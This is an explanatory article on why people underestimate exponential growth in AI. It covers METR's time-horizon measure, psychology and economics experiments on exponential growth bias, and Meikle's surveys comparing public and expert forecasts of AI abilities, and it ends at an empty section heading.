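# Underestimating exponential improvement in AI, and reasoning about systems far beyond today's

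## Exponential growth and what is said to grow in AI

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from what present systems can do. Many writers think these forecasts are too low, because AI improves exponentially while people picture improvement as a straight line. Their claim relies on undisputed mathematics, but also on psychology and measurements of AI that are heavily disputed.

### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

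A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in each equal period. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period instead. The growth rate is the fraction that the quantity gains per period, such as 5% a year, and the doubling time is the time it takes to double. If N0 is the starting amount and d the doubling time, the amount after a time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

The exponent t/d is the number of doublings. In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, the physicist Albert Bartlett (1978) estimates doubling time by dividing 70, which is roughly 100 times the natural logarithm of 2, by the percentage growth per period. Growth of 5% a year therefore means a doubling every 14 years. This shortcut fails for very fast growth. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by about 228% a year, and dividing 70 by 228 gives a doubling time of under four months.

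METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has reported a doubling time of about seven months for one measure of AI. A quantity that doubles every seven months goes through 60/7, or about 8.57, doublings in five years, which multiplies it by 2^8.57, or about 380. An observer might see the quantity grow by an amount equal to its starting size in the first seven months and expect the same gain in every seven months after that.

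| Time elapsed | Doubling every 7 months | Adding the first gain every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2 times the start | 2 times the start |
| 14 months | 4 times | 3 times |
| 28 months | 16 times | 5 times |
| 42 months | 64 times | 7 times |
| 60 months | about 380 times | about 9.6 times |

The observer's forecast is exactly right after seven months and too low by a factor of 40 after five years. Most of the shortfall comes late, because each doubling adds as much as the entire quantity before it. Bartlett illustrates this with the legend of a chessboard that has one grain of wheat on the first square and twice as many on each square as on the one before. The sixth square holds 32 grains, more than the 31 on the first five squares combined.

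Even someone who understands the formula can make a poor forecast, because the result depends heavily on the doubling time, d. If d is one year, five years bring 32-fold growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which would bring roughly 16,000-fold growth over the same period.

Numbers like these span too wide a range for an ordinary graph, so people usually plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal factors. The step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A line that bends downwards means the growth rate is falling, even if the quantity still gains more each year than the year before.

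Steady percentage growth forms a straight line on semi-logarithmic paper, which makes it tempting to extrapolate, or extend the trend beyond the data. Bartlett's lecture *Arithmetic, Population and Energy* describes a class of non-science students who plotted the cost of gall bladder surgery this way, starting from $361 in 1950. The first four points lay on a line of about 6% growth a year, and the last three on a steeper line of almost 10%. Extending the steeper line to 2000 took the students a ruler and a few minutes and gave a price of $25,000, but that forecast rested on only three data points.

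### The quantities that people call AI progress

People who say that AI grows exponentially may be referring to quite different quantities. Some mean the computing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. This input can double without the resulting model becoming twice as good at any particular task. Others mean the price of computing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. He found that this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, and every year by the time he wrote. His plot shows that calculation became cheaper, but it does not measure how much intelligence the calculation yields.

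A benchmark is a fixed set of scored test questions. The scores are easy to collect but hard to extrapolate. No system can score above 100%, so the curve has to flatten near the top however fast the systems improve. A rise from 20% to 40% also does not mean that ability has doubled. Researchers avoid the 100% limit by combining many benchmarks into an index, but the size of one index point then depends on the statistical model used to build the index.

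Measures of ability need not move together either. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, the research organisation Epoch AI compared four of them and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including its own capabilities index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A steady rise in the logarithm of a quantity is exponential growth in the quantity itself, so the same series of models can improve steadily in index points while its time horizon, measured in hours, grows exponentially. The claim that AI is improving exponentially therefore has no definite meaning without a unit of measurement.

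The time horizon is measured in human working time, a unit most people can picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. One of the paper's tasks is to write a short program that converts data from one format to another, when the worker has to infer the conversion rules from examples. It takes a skilled person 56 minutes. A model with a 50% time horizon of 56 minutes would be expected to succeed about half the time on tasks of that length. The paper's shortest example, a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. The longest, writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests stock trades, takes eight hours.

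To find a model's horizon, METR first times skilled professionals on the tasks. It then has an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer) attempt each task several times, and fits this curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half, so the predicted success rate is 50% when t equals h.

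METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of the measure. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could split them. The horizon also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%.

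The economic effect of AI is even further removed from what a time horizon measures. METR rejects the inference that a model with an eight-hour horizon, the length of a working day, could do anybody's job. The human times come from people new to the task, who are more like freshly hired contractors than people who know the work. When Kwa and colleagues tried out some of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons differ greatly between fields. Most jobs also involve other people and have results that no program can score. A time horizon could therefore double on schedule for years while employment and output hardly changed. Employment and output could also change abruptly if one last missing ability had been holding back everything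 else.

### Misjudging the level, the speed and the consequences

"People underestimate AI" can mean that they misjudge what systems can do now, how fast systems improve, or what a given improvement would lead to. These mistakes make a forecast wrong by different amounts.

If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a person who thinks today's horizon is a tenth of its true value will expect each milestone about 23 months too late, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. The delay is the same however far ahead the forecast reaches. Likewise, a person who overestimates today's horizon will expect each milestone too early by a fixed amount. The essay *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's published 80% horizons are too high by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty, but it estimates that this changes forecast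 dates by no more than about a year.

Errors in an estimated growth rate compound over time. If a quantity doubles every seven months, a forecast that starts from the correct level but assumes a doubling time of twelve months will be too low by a factor of 12 after five years and about 140 after ten.

People can also predict the curve correctly but misjudge its results. Kurzweil gives the early internet as an example. During the 1980s it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the general public did not notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and everyone noticed. The number of nodes quadrupled both times, so no one could have predicted from the growth rate alone when the internet would start to matter to people who did not work on it. Someone who concludes from an eight-hour horizon that office work is ending makes a similar mistake, but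 by expecting too much.

Because these mistakes are separate, they can offset one another. A person who overrates today's chatbots but expects little improvement may make a decent forecast for a few years ahead, though for bad reasons. Evidence about one mistake also does not settle whether people make the others. An experiment in which people fail to project a growing number correctly is evidence about how they judge the speed of improvement, but not about whether they know what current AI can do.

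### The claim that people think linearly

The best-known version of the claim comes from a lecture by Bartlett about population growth and fuel consumption, not AI. The lecture opens by calling "our inability to understand the exponential function" humanity's "greatest shortcoming". In his memoir, *Exponential Recollections*, Bartlett traces the lecture to a talk for premedical students at the University of Colorado on 19 September 1969. He gave it some 1,500 times over the next 34 years.

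Bartlett's evidence was anecdotal. After one talk, a banker asked him whether this was the arithmetic of compound interest, and said he had known that it applied to dollars but not that it applied to people. Bartlett himself had often read that American coal would last 500 years at present rates of use. When he calculated how long it would last if use kept growing, he got 46 years, a result that growth of about 8% a year is enough to produce. He assumed he had made a typing error, then that the calculator was faulty, and believed the figure only after doing the sum by hand. He was a physicist who knew the formula, yet his intuition was off by a factor of ten. These anecdotes are not enough to establish how common such errors are or how large they usually are.

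Kurzweil wrote that most long-range forecasts of technology, including AI, rest on an "intuitive linear" view, which assumes that progress will continue at its recent pace. Even people who have lived through an acceleration make this assumption, he argued, because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks nearly straight and recent experience dominates memory. He calculated that if the rate of progress doubles every decade, a century of progress "at today's rate" will take only 25 years. Doubling exactly every ten years gives about 30 years, but Kurzweil also believed that the doublings themselves were speeding up, which would shorten the time. A deeper difficulty is that progress, unlike oil or wheat, has no agreed unit of measurement.

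Bartlett and Kurzweil describe somewhat different failings. Bartlett's listeners hear "7% a year" and do not see what it leads to, while Kurzweil's forecasters never notice that growth is following a constant percentage. Teaching people the rule of 70 might help with the first problem but not the second. Later writers tend to merge the two. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) cite Bartlett's remark in an argument about the dangers of AI and add that humans have a bias towards linear extrapolation. A physicist's aphorism about population is too little evidence for that argument. Whether people make this mistake, and whether they make it about AI, needs to be tested.

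One doubt about the claim is that the trend may not be exponential, in which case a person who expects slower growth may be right. The usual alternative is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first, then bends and levels off. The main point of Bartlett's lecture was that steady growth in a finite space has to stop. His examples were American electricity use and world oil production, which both grew at around 7% a year for decades but stopped doing so in the 1970s. Kurzweil also thought that each method grows exponentially only until it has exhausted its potential, but he expected a new method to take over every time, and his long-run forecast depends on that.

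Researchers measuring AI progress disagree about whether it is slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's data and concluded that growth had already passed its inflection point, where it stops speeding up and starts to slow. If they are right, less than one more doubling of the plotted quantity would remain on a standard symmetrical sigmoid, which has its inflection point at half the final level. Responding to fits of this kind in general, METR says that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. But if early data cannot locate a ceiling, they cannot rule out a nearby one either, which is a reason for both sides to be less confident.

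The other doubt is that people may overestimate AI as often as they underestimate it, and that those who complain about linear thinking cite only the underestimates. Kurzweil himself thought that people "overestimate what can be achieved in the short term" because they leave out necessary details, and underestimate the long term because they ignore exponential growth. If he was right, overly optimistic forecasts for the next year would not be evidence against the claim that people expect too little of the next thirty.

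## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

In the 1970s, psychologists began measuring the error that Bartlett complained of, first with rows of numbers and later with interest rates, graphs and epidemics. Most of the people they tested expected far too little growth. But people can fail at such tasks in several ways, not all of which matter for forecasts of AI.

### Continuing a series of numbers

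In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria published what seems to have been the first experiment on how people judge exponential growth. They gave participants an index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked for an intuitive guess at its value five years after the last figure. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach about 22,000. Ninety percent of participants guessed less than half of that.

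Wagenaar and Sagaria described the guesses with a simple model, which Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, restate. If a series really grows by the factor e^b each year (e is about 2.718), people continue it as if it grew each year by the factor

k × e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the exponent that a person takes into account, and k is a general readiness to name large numbers, whatever the growth. Both equal 1 for an accurate forecaster. For most participants β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. If k is 1, a β of 0.20 turns growth of 172% a year into growth of 22%, and a β of 0.04 turns it into 4%. Someone with a β of 0.20 would expect the index above to reach about 400, which is lower than even a straight-line projection, since adding the last year's gain of 93 five more times gives 613.

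Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, tested whether more data improves forecasts. They gave 128 psychology students in Leiden 20 seconds for each problem. All the students saw series that followed the same curves, but some saw three points on each curve, some five and some seven. The table gives the typical forecast for the slowest-growing series, calculated from the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the answers. The correct value is about 8,100.

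| Numbers shown | Typical forecast | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 20, 148 | about 780 | 10 |
| 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | about 440 | 19 |
| 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 | about 320 | 26 |

More points made the forecasts worse. Wagenaar and Timmers suspected that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink as the numbers get closer together. The students who saw three points did better only because the big jumps gave them a general feeling that the answer would be large. Their β was near zero, like everyone else's, so they weren't really better at perceiving growth. Wagenaar and Timmers had seen the same effect in experiments without numbers, including some with duckweed spreading over a pond. On this evidence, a chart of AI progress will not become easier to judge by eye as it gains points for new models.

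The psychologist Gregory Jones proposed a rival explanation, that people fit a polynomial to the numbers, meaning a curve such as a parabola, which rises more slowly than an exponential in the long run. The simplest polynomial through the three points above gives a forecast of 737, close to what the students said. The simplest polynomial through the seven points gives 4,035, but the students' forecasts were lower with seven points than with three. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, still argued that a polynomial fits another set of results, on inflation, better than Wagenaar's model does. Jones and Wagenaar agreed that people underestimate exponential growth but disagreed about which mental shortcut they use.

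People judged exponential change much more accurately when the series fell instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which should reach about 3 after five more years. Among students asked for the final value, the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, about three times the figure for rising series, and the best quarter were close to correct. Students asked when the series would reach a given level did better still, and three quarters of them gave dates no more than about two years late.

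In a second experiment, 27 students saw pairs of curves that would reach the edge of the graph at the same moment. In 67% of judgments, they expected the curve that bent mostly early on to arrive first. Timmers and Wagenaar's explanation is that a falling exponential has already covered most of its range in the part people can see, while a rising one still has nearly all of its range to cover. They suggested presenting rising prices, for example, as the shrinking amount of petrol that a dollar buys.

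In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and uses it to warn that researchers can repeat errors for decades by citing work they have not checked. The value of 0.20 for β is therefore somewhat doubtful. The general finding does not depend on it, because researchers using quite different methods and much broader samples found an error in the same direction.

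In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people with scatterplots. Participants extended linear trends accurately and with little bias, but underestimated noisy exponential ones. This difference rules out general caution about large numbers and a general inability to read graphs as explanations.

### A formula for partial compounding

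Economists took up the question because compound interest also grows exponentially. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, describe exponential growth bias as a tendency to see exponential curves as straighter than they are when judging them by intuition. Their general model makes few assumptions about the shape of the error. In it, biased people perceive less growth than there is, but still expect more growth at higher rates and over longer periods. They underestimate both what savings will earn and what a loan will cost.

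Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, reduced the bias to a single number, α, which measures how accurately a person perceives compounding. When $1 grows at a rate i for T periods, the person expects it to become

p = (1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

If α is 1, the second term is zero and the formula gives ordinary compound interest. If α is 0, the formula becomes 1 + iT, which is simple interest and grows in a straight line. For values in between, people answer as if part of the interest were reinvested and the rest were set aside without earning interest.

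Levy and Tasoff asked participants what $100 would be worth after growing at 10% per period for 20 periods. The correct answer is 100 × 1.1^20, or about $673. A person with an α of 0 adds $10 twenty times and arrives at $300. At an α of 0.53, the median in their sample, the formula gives 100 × (1.053^20 + 0.47 × 0.1 × 20), or about $375. That is much less than halfway from $300 to $673, even though the α is about halfway along the scale.

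Levy and Tasoff's model and Wagenaar and Sagaria's make different predictions about growth over a single period. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's model, a person with a β of 0.20 would already underestimate it. In Levy and Tasoff's, nobody does, whatever their α, because interest has not yet compounded. About three quarters of Levy and Tasoff's participants correctly worked out what $100 becomes after one period at 4%. Mistakes on this question were unrelated to α, so the bias is not just a weakness with percentages.

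The formula gives a rough idea of how the bias might affect a forecast of AI. If a quantity doubles every seven months, a person who thinks in seven-month periods and has the median α of 0.53 will expect about 42-fold growth in five years, instead of the true 380-fold. In the long run, this person expects the quantity to double about every 11 months. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has shown that α stays the same when the growth rate is 100% per period instead of 10%.

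In this model, the error is also larger when someone states growth over a shorter period, because there are more rounds of compounding to overlook. Doubling every seven months is the same as growing by about 10.4% a month or 228% a year. Over five years, a person who ignores compounding would expect about 7-fold growth from the monthly figure and 12-fold from the yearly one. Levy and Tasoff point to a British payday lender that advertised its loans at "1 percent per day", which compounds to 3,778% a year.

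### How many people have the bias

Levy and Tasoff asked 569 adults from a nationally representative U.S. panel ten questions. The participants worked at home, had a week to finish, could use any tools or ask anyone for help, and earned up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. Even so, 33% of them had an α of zero, and only 4% were essentially correct.

The errors were not always large. Levy and Tasoff note that at 5% interest over 20 periods, a person with an α of 0 gives an answer 25% too low, and a person with an α of 0.9 gives one only 5% too low. The bias causes large errors mainly at high rates or over long periods, and most AI trends that people argue about involve both.

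Levy and Tasoff found no link between α and education, age, race or sex. But students at the Claremont Colleges in California did better than the general public when Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, gave them similar questions. Only 16% of the students ignored compounding completely, and their median α was 0.71, even though they had no calculators and the public could look up the answers. In an experiment from the *Journal of Economic Psychology*, quoted by the economics website Econlib (2009), experts and men underestimated growth less than others did. Years of schooling may be too crude a measure, and practice with this kind of calculation could matter more.

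Growth of 5% a year adds up to 238.64% over 25 years. In an experiment that Econlib quotes, between 88.9% and 92.1% of participants, depending on the group, gave a lower figure. The blogger who quoted it took this as a sign that the public is too pessimistic about the economy. Pessimism cannot be the whole explanation, because people also underestimate how their debts grow, which is an optimistic error. Research that Levy and Tasoff cite found that American adults underestimate how many payments it will take to clear a credit card balance. People can also make the error without a motive, since Wagenaar's participants made it with numbers that had no bearing on their own lives.

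### Confidence, saving and debt

People who know that their intuition is poor can use a calculator or ask someone. Levy and Tasoff's Claremont experiment tested whether people do know. Each student answered 32 questions and was paid up to $25 for the accuracy of one answer, which a computer picked at random. The students also said how much they would pay for the correct answer to each question. The 48 students who worked without help earned about $11.33 per question on average, so the correct answer was worth about $13.67 to them, but they offered $5.70. By this measure, 86% of them were overconfident, and those with the lowest α tended to be the most overconfident.

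Students who received a spreadsheet earned an average of 14 cents more than those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A spreadsheet multiplies correctly, but its user still has to know what to multiply. Yet the students had been willing to pay more than $4 for it. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) similarly found, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, that the amount participants would pay for help with the arithmetic had hardly any relation to how much the help improved their answers. Research prompted by the pandemic, such as *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), found the same overconfidence.

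The link to household finances is fairly consistent, though mostly correlational. Stango and Zinman used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 in which respondents estimated the total repayments on a loan and then the interest rate those repayments implied. About 98% gave a rate that was too low. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less than similar households, and also had more to gain from financial advice. Levy and Tasoff caution that this evidence rests on a single unpaid question with several steps of arithmetic, and that the answers also reflect what people believe about typical interest rates.

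Levy and Tasoff's own measure avoids that problem. Among the 296 participants they could match to financial records, those with an α of 1 had between 55% and 90% more assets than those with an α of 0, after adjusting for income, age, education and household size. Levy and Tasoff acknowledge that wealth could also make people better at interest calculations. In a separate representative sample, Goda and colleagues found a difference of about 40% in retirement savings. McKenzie and Liersch (2011), in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, asked people more directly, and most expected 40 years of savings to grow in a straight line.

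Later work by Stango and Zinman comes closer to showing cause and effect. Before American law forced lenders to disclose annual interest rates, the most biased borrowers paid higher rates than the least biased. Stango and Zinman found that this gap narrowed once lenders had to comply. Disclosure gave borrowers the result of a calculation they would otherwise have got wrong, without making them any better at compounding.

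### Ways to reduce the error, and the COVID-19 experiments

Simple aids have a mixed record. Levy and Tasoff showed 185 of their participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate, with an adjustable time scale. For the simplest questions, participants could almost read the answer off the graph, yet this group did no better than the 384 who saw no graph. Levy and Tasoff suspect that the people a graph could have helped were already using their own tools. The 6% who reported using an online calculator had a median α of 0.96, although careful people may just be more likely to use one. Explaining compounding face to face may work better. Levy and Tasoff cite a study in rural China where this, combined with financial advice, had a large effect on savings.

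The spread of the coronavirus in spring 2020 was fast and had high stakes, which makes it the nearest parallel to AI in this literature. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies run in the United States at the end of March. Participants perceived the growth of the virus as closer to linear than it was, and conservatives did so more than liberals. Participants who were instructed on how to avoid the bias gave higher estimates and were more willing to support social distancing. This is some evidence that misjudging growth affects which policies people want. It is weaker evidence that the instructions improved understanding, because people who are told that most guesses are too low have a reason to guess higher even if they don't follow the mathematics.

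Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether the wording of a question affects how well people judge exponential growth. Most participants drastically underestimated how many infections a slower spread would prevent. The error shrank when the experimenters described the spread by its doubling time instead of its growth rate. When they asked how much time slowing the spread would gain, rather than how many cases it would prevent, the median answer was correct.

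The reason is probably that time is easier to reason about. Suppose cases double every three days and a lockdown slows this to every six. After 30 days, cases will have grown 32-fold instead of 1,024-fold, which hardly anyone would guess. But any given number of cases will take twice as long to reach. Timmers and Wagenaar's students were also better at naming a date than a value. It would be sensible to ask people when an AI system will reach some level of ability rather than how able AI will be in ten years, though none of these experiments tested that.

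Logarithmic graphs are harder to judge than ordinary ones. Ciccione and colleagues' participants were good at extending straight lines, but readers of a logarithmic graph must also convert the line back into quantities. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed Americans the same data on COVID-19 deaths on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. Those who saw the logarithmic graph understood it less well and predicted less accurately. Researchers who publish AI trends on logarithmic axes are using a format that suits them and their colleagues but may give the public the impression of steady, modest progress.

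### When people expect too much growth

The same mental habits can produce overestimates. If an investment gains 10% and then loses 10%, the investor ends up with 1% less than at the start, but many people would say the two cancel out, because they average the percentages instead of multiplying the growth factors. Levy and Tasoff asked participants about an asset whose ups and downs left its value unchanged. 58% thought it would rise, 22% thought it would fall, and only 20% correctly said it would stay the same. An asset that gains 60% in odd periods and nothing in even ones grows by an average of 26.5% per period, but someone who averages the percentages expects 30%.

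Levy and Tasoff also describe an experiment by Ensthaler and colleagues in which an asset had equal chances of gaining 70% or losing 60% in each period. A gain followed by a loss leaves 1.7 × 0.4, or 68%, of the money, so the typical outcome after many periods is close to nothing. Participants greatly overestimated it. Published averages for AI progress usually come from fitting a line to all the data, so they do not contain this mistake, but a person who averages a year of very fast progress and a flat one may still make it.

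Experiments on shrinking quantities give conflicting results. When Levy and Tasoff stated a negative interest rate, people who got the answer wrong tended to expect too little money to be left, as they would if they subtracted the same amount each time. Timmers and Wagenaar instead showed students a falling series of numbers, and most expected the decline to be slower than it was. No single formula seems to fit people's answers to both versions of the problem.

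The larger source of overestimates is growth that slows. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most exponential processes eventually reach some limit, so an S-shaped logistic curve may describe the long run better. Wagenaar and Timmers ruled this out in their experiment by telling students to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited". Timmers and Wagenaar used a similar condition for falling series, and questions about interest state the rate for every period. A person who expects growth to slow has misunderstood the question in these tasks, but may be right outside the laboratory.

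Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and nearly doubles every period at first, but follows a symmetrical sigmoid that levels off at 1,000. Two forecasters ignore the ceiling. One calculates the doublings perfectly, and the other has Levy and Tasoff's median α of 0.53.

| Periods elapsed | Actual value | Forecast with perfect doubling | Forecast with an α of 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 11 |
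| 10 | 506 | 1,024 | 75 |
| 15 | 970 | 32,768 | 596 |

After five periods, the biased forecaster is badly wrong and the careful one is almost exactly right. After fifteen, the careful forecaster is too high by a factor of 34, while the biased one is only 39% too low. Anyone scoring the forecasts at that point would prefer the biased one, even though neither forecaster understood the process and the biased one came closer only because two errors partly cancelled out.

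The experiments are hard to apply to AI mainly because every participant faced a problem whose right answer the experimenters could calculate in advance, and AI forecasts have no such answer. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the same data that METR extrapolates as an exponential. Until someone settles which curve is correct, nobody can say whether a low forecast comes from exponential growth bias or from a reasonable belief that growth will slow. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask people separately whether they expect the present growth rate to last and what they think would happen if it did, because exponential growth bias is a mistake about the second question.

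The participants also differ from professional AI forecasters. Most were students or members of the public who answered within seconds, or for small sums of money. A professional who has decided that AI's time horizon doubles every seven months will use a computer to extend the trend correctly. Professionals are more likely to misjudge which quantity to extend, which years to include or how long the trend will last, and none of these experiments measured those mistakes. The bias is more likely to affect voters, officials and managers who form an impression from a chart or a growth rate without calculating anything.

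## Studies of how people judge AI's abilities

For his doctoral dissertation in business administration, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) asked members of the public about AI itself. He argues that people underestimate AI because they misjudge exponential growth and because they engage in motivated reasoning, which means judging a claim partly by whether they want it to be true. He ran six studies on Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Some of his results support the argument, but several are weaker than he suggests, and one goes against it.

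### What the public thought AI could do in 2017

In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers or robots became, or would become, able to do each of twelve tasks. People could give a year or answer "never". He counted four of the tasks as already done, four as arguable and four as not done.

| Task | Median answer | Answered "never" | Status in 2017, according to Meikle |
|---|---|---|---|
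| Beat a human at matching images | 2020 | 10% | Done in 2015 |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2030 | 15% | Done in 2016 |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2020 | 7% | Done in 2017 |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2020 | 5% | Done in 2017 |
| Translate as well as a human | 2025 | 15% | Arguable |
| Write news articles that pass as human | 2030 | 29% | Arguable |
| Produce music that passes as human | 2030 | 30% | Arguable |
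| Write programs comparable to human ones | 2030 | 15% | Arguable |
| Host a game show | 2030 | 26% | Not done |
| Organise a fundraiser | 2050 | 41% | Not done |
| Write a blockbuster screenplay | Never | 52% | Not done |
| Found a religion | Never | 73% | Not done |

More than half the participants gave a future date for each of the four completed tasks. The median answer was three to five years late for three of them and 14 years late for identifying cancer. But Meikle used a generous standard for the cancer task, relying on a television report about IBM's Watson, a system that recommended the same treatments as doctors for 99% of 1,000 cancer patients. Recommending treatments for people known to have cancer is different from identifying the cancer, so someone who answered 2030 may have applied a stricter standard.

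Some of the "never" answers were probably careless. When he tested part of the wording on 32 people, two did not understand it. This did not surprise him, because workers on the site routinely fail attention checks.

The survey also measured whether people had followed the news, which has little to do with understanding exponential growth. Someone who had not heard of Libratus, the program that beat four poker professionals over 20 days in 2017, would give a late date even if they understood compounding well. Because all four completed tasks were recent successes for AI, the survey could not detect people who credited machines with abilities they lacked.

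The arguable tasks are a fairer test because nobody could look up the answers. Each required the machine's work to satisfy 100 random people. OpenAI reported in 2020 that readers could tell short news articles by its model GPT-3 from human ones only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That was ten years before the public's median date. For music, the streaming company Deezer and the pollster Ipsos reported in 2025 that 97% of 9,000 listeners failed to tell AI tracks from human ones, though this was a company's survey and not a controlled experiment.

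Members of the public are poor judges of computer code, but DeepMind's AlphaCode already finished around the middle of the field in programming contests in 2022. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of more than two hours on METR's mostly software tasks. The public's guess of 2025 for translation was closer. In 2018, Microsoft claimed that its system matched human translators on Chinese news, but other researchers soon found that raters still preferred the human translations when they read whole documents instead of single sentences.

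So the typical participant's predictions were several years too late for news, music and probably code, and between 15% and 30% of participants had said that these things would never happen. This is the dissertation's best evidence that the public expected too little of AI, but it comes from only four tasks, all of which involve producing text or sound, where progress has been unusually fast.

In a pilot study, Meikle asked 100 people when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States, and the median answer was 2055. At a conference, he asked the same question of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Russell said he was more pessimistic than most experts and thought it probably would not happen until 2025 or 2030. Meikle presented the gap as a sign that the public would be surprised by how soon self-driving cars became common.

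The public's forecast has held up better so far. Russell's earlier date has passed and his later one is almost out of reach, but 2055 is still possible. By September 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo had covered about 127 million miles in total without a human driver, while Americans drive more than three trillion miles every year. Even if Waymo covered 127 million miles in a single year and doubled its mileage every year after that, it would need more than 14 years to reach 90% of the miles Americans drive.

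Meikle argued that a self-driving car 34% as capable as a human driver needs only one more tripling to match the human, but nobody has a unit for measuring that capability. The share of miles driven by self-driving cars also depends on prices, laws and how often people replace their cars, so a forecast of that share can fail even if the technology improves on schedule.

### Laypeople compared with experts

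Meikle expected the public to give later dates than experts for the arrival of human-level AI. He gave 388 people questions from two earlier surveys of AI specialists. One survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The other asked about a version of the Turing test that a computer passes if a questioner cannot tell after an hour of typed conversation whether the answers come from a person. The table gives each group's median estimate of the year by which success would reach a given probability.

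| Probability | Machine intelligence: public | Machine intelligence: experts | Turing test: public | Turing test: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2021 | 2022 | 2020 | 2020 or 2022 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2045 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 90% | 2055 | 2075 | 2050 | 2075 |

The public's dates in the table were never later than the experts' and were mostly earlier. The public's 90% dates were 20 to 25 years earlier. The dissertation gives two different years for the experts' 10% date on the Turing test.

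The comparison has problems. The experts answered between 2009 and 2013, before most of the progress the public had seen by 2017. Only 21 experts answered the question about the Turing test, all of them at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all kinds of work. People at such a conference were probably optimistic, which makes the public's even earlier dates more striking. Meikle did not have the experts' individual answers and so could not test whether the differences were due to chance.

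These answers seem to conflict with the first survey, in which more than half the participants thought a computer would never write a blockbuster screenplay. But the two questions set different standards, since a typical human cannot write a blockbuster either. A vague, general question may also remind people of decades of films about robots, while a specific one makes them imagine how a computer would do the task. If so, the public's apparent optimism depends heavily on how the question is worded.

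The public's median guess for when a machine would pass the Turing test, 2030, now looks better than the experts' median of 2040. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* reports that a machine has already passed. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* reports that human judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the real human in 73% of cases, but also notes doubts about whether the test is valid. The judges talked with the machine for about five minutes, much less than the hour that the participants making the guesses had in mind, but the result still seems to favor the earlier date.

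### Growth rates and unwelcome conclusions

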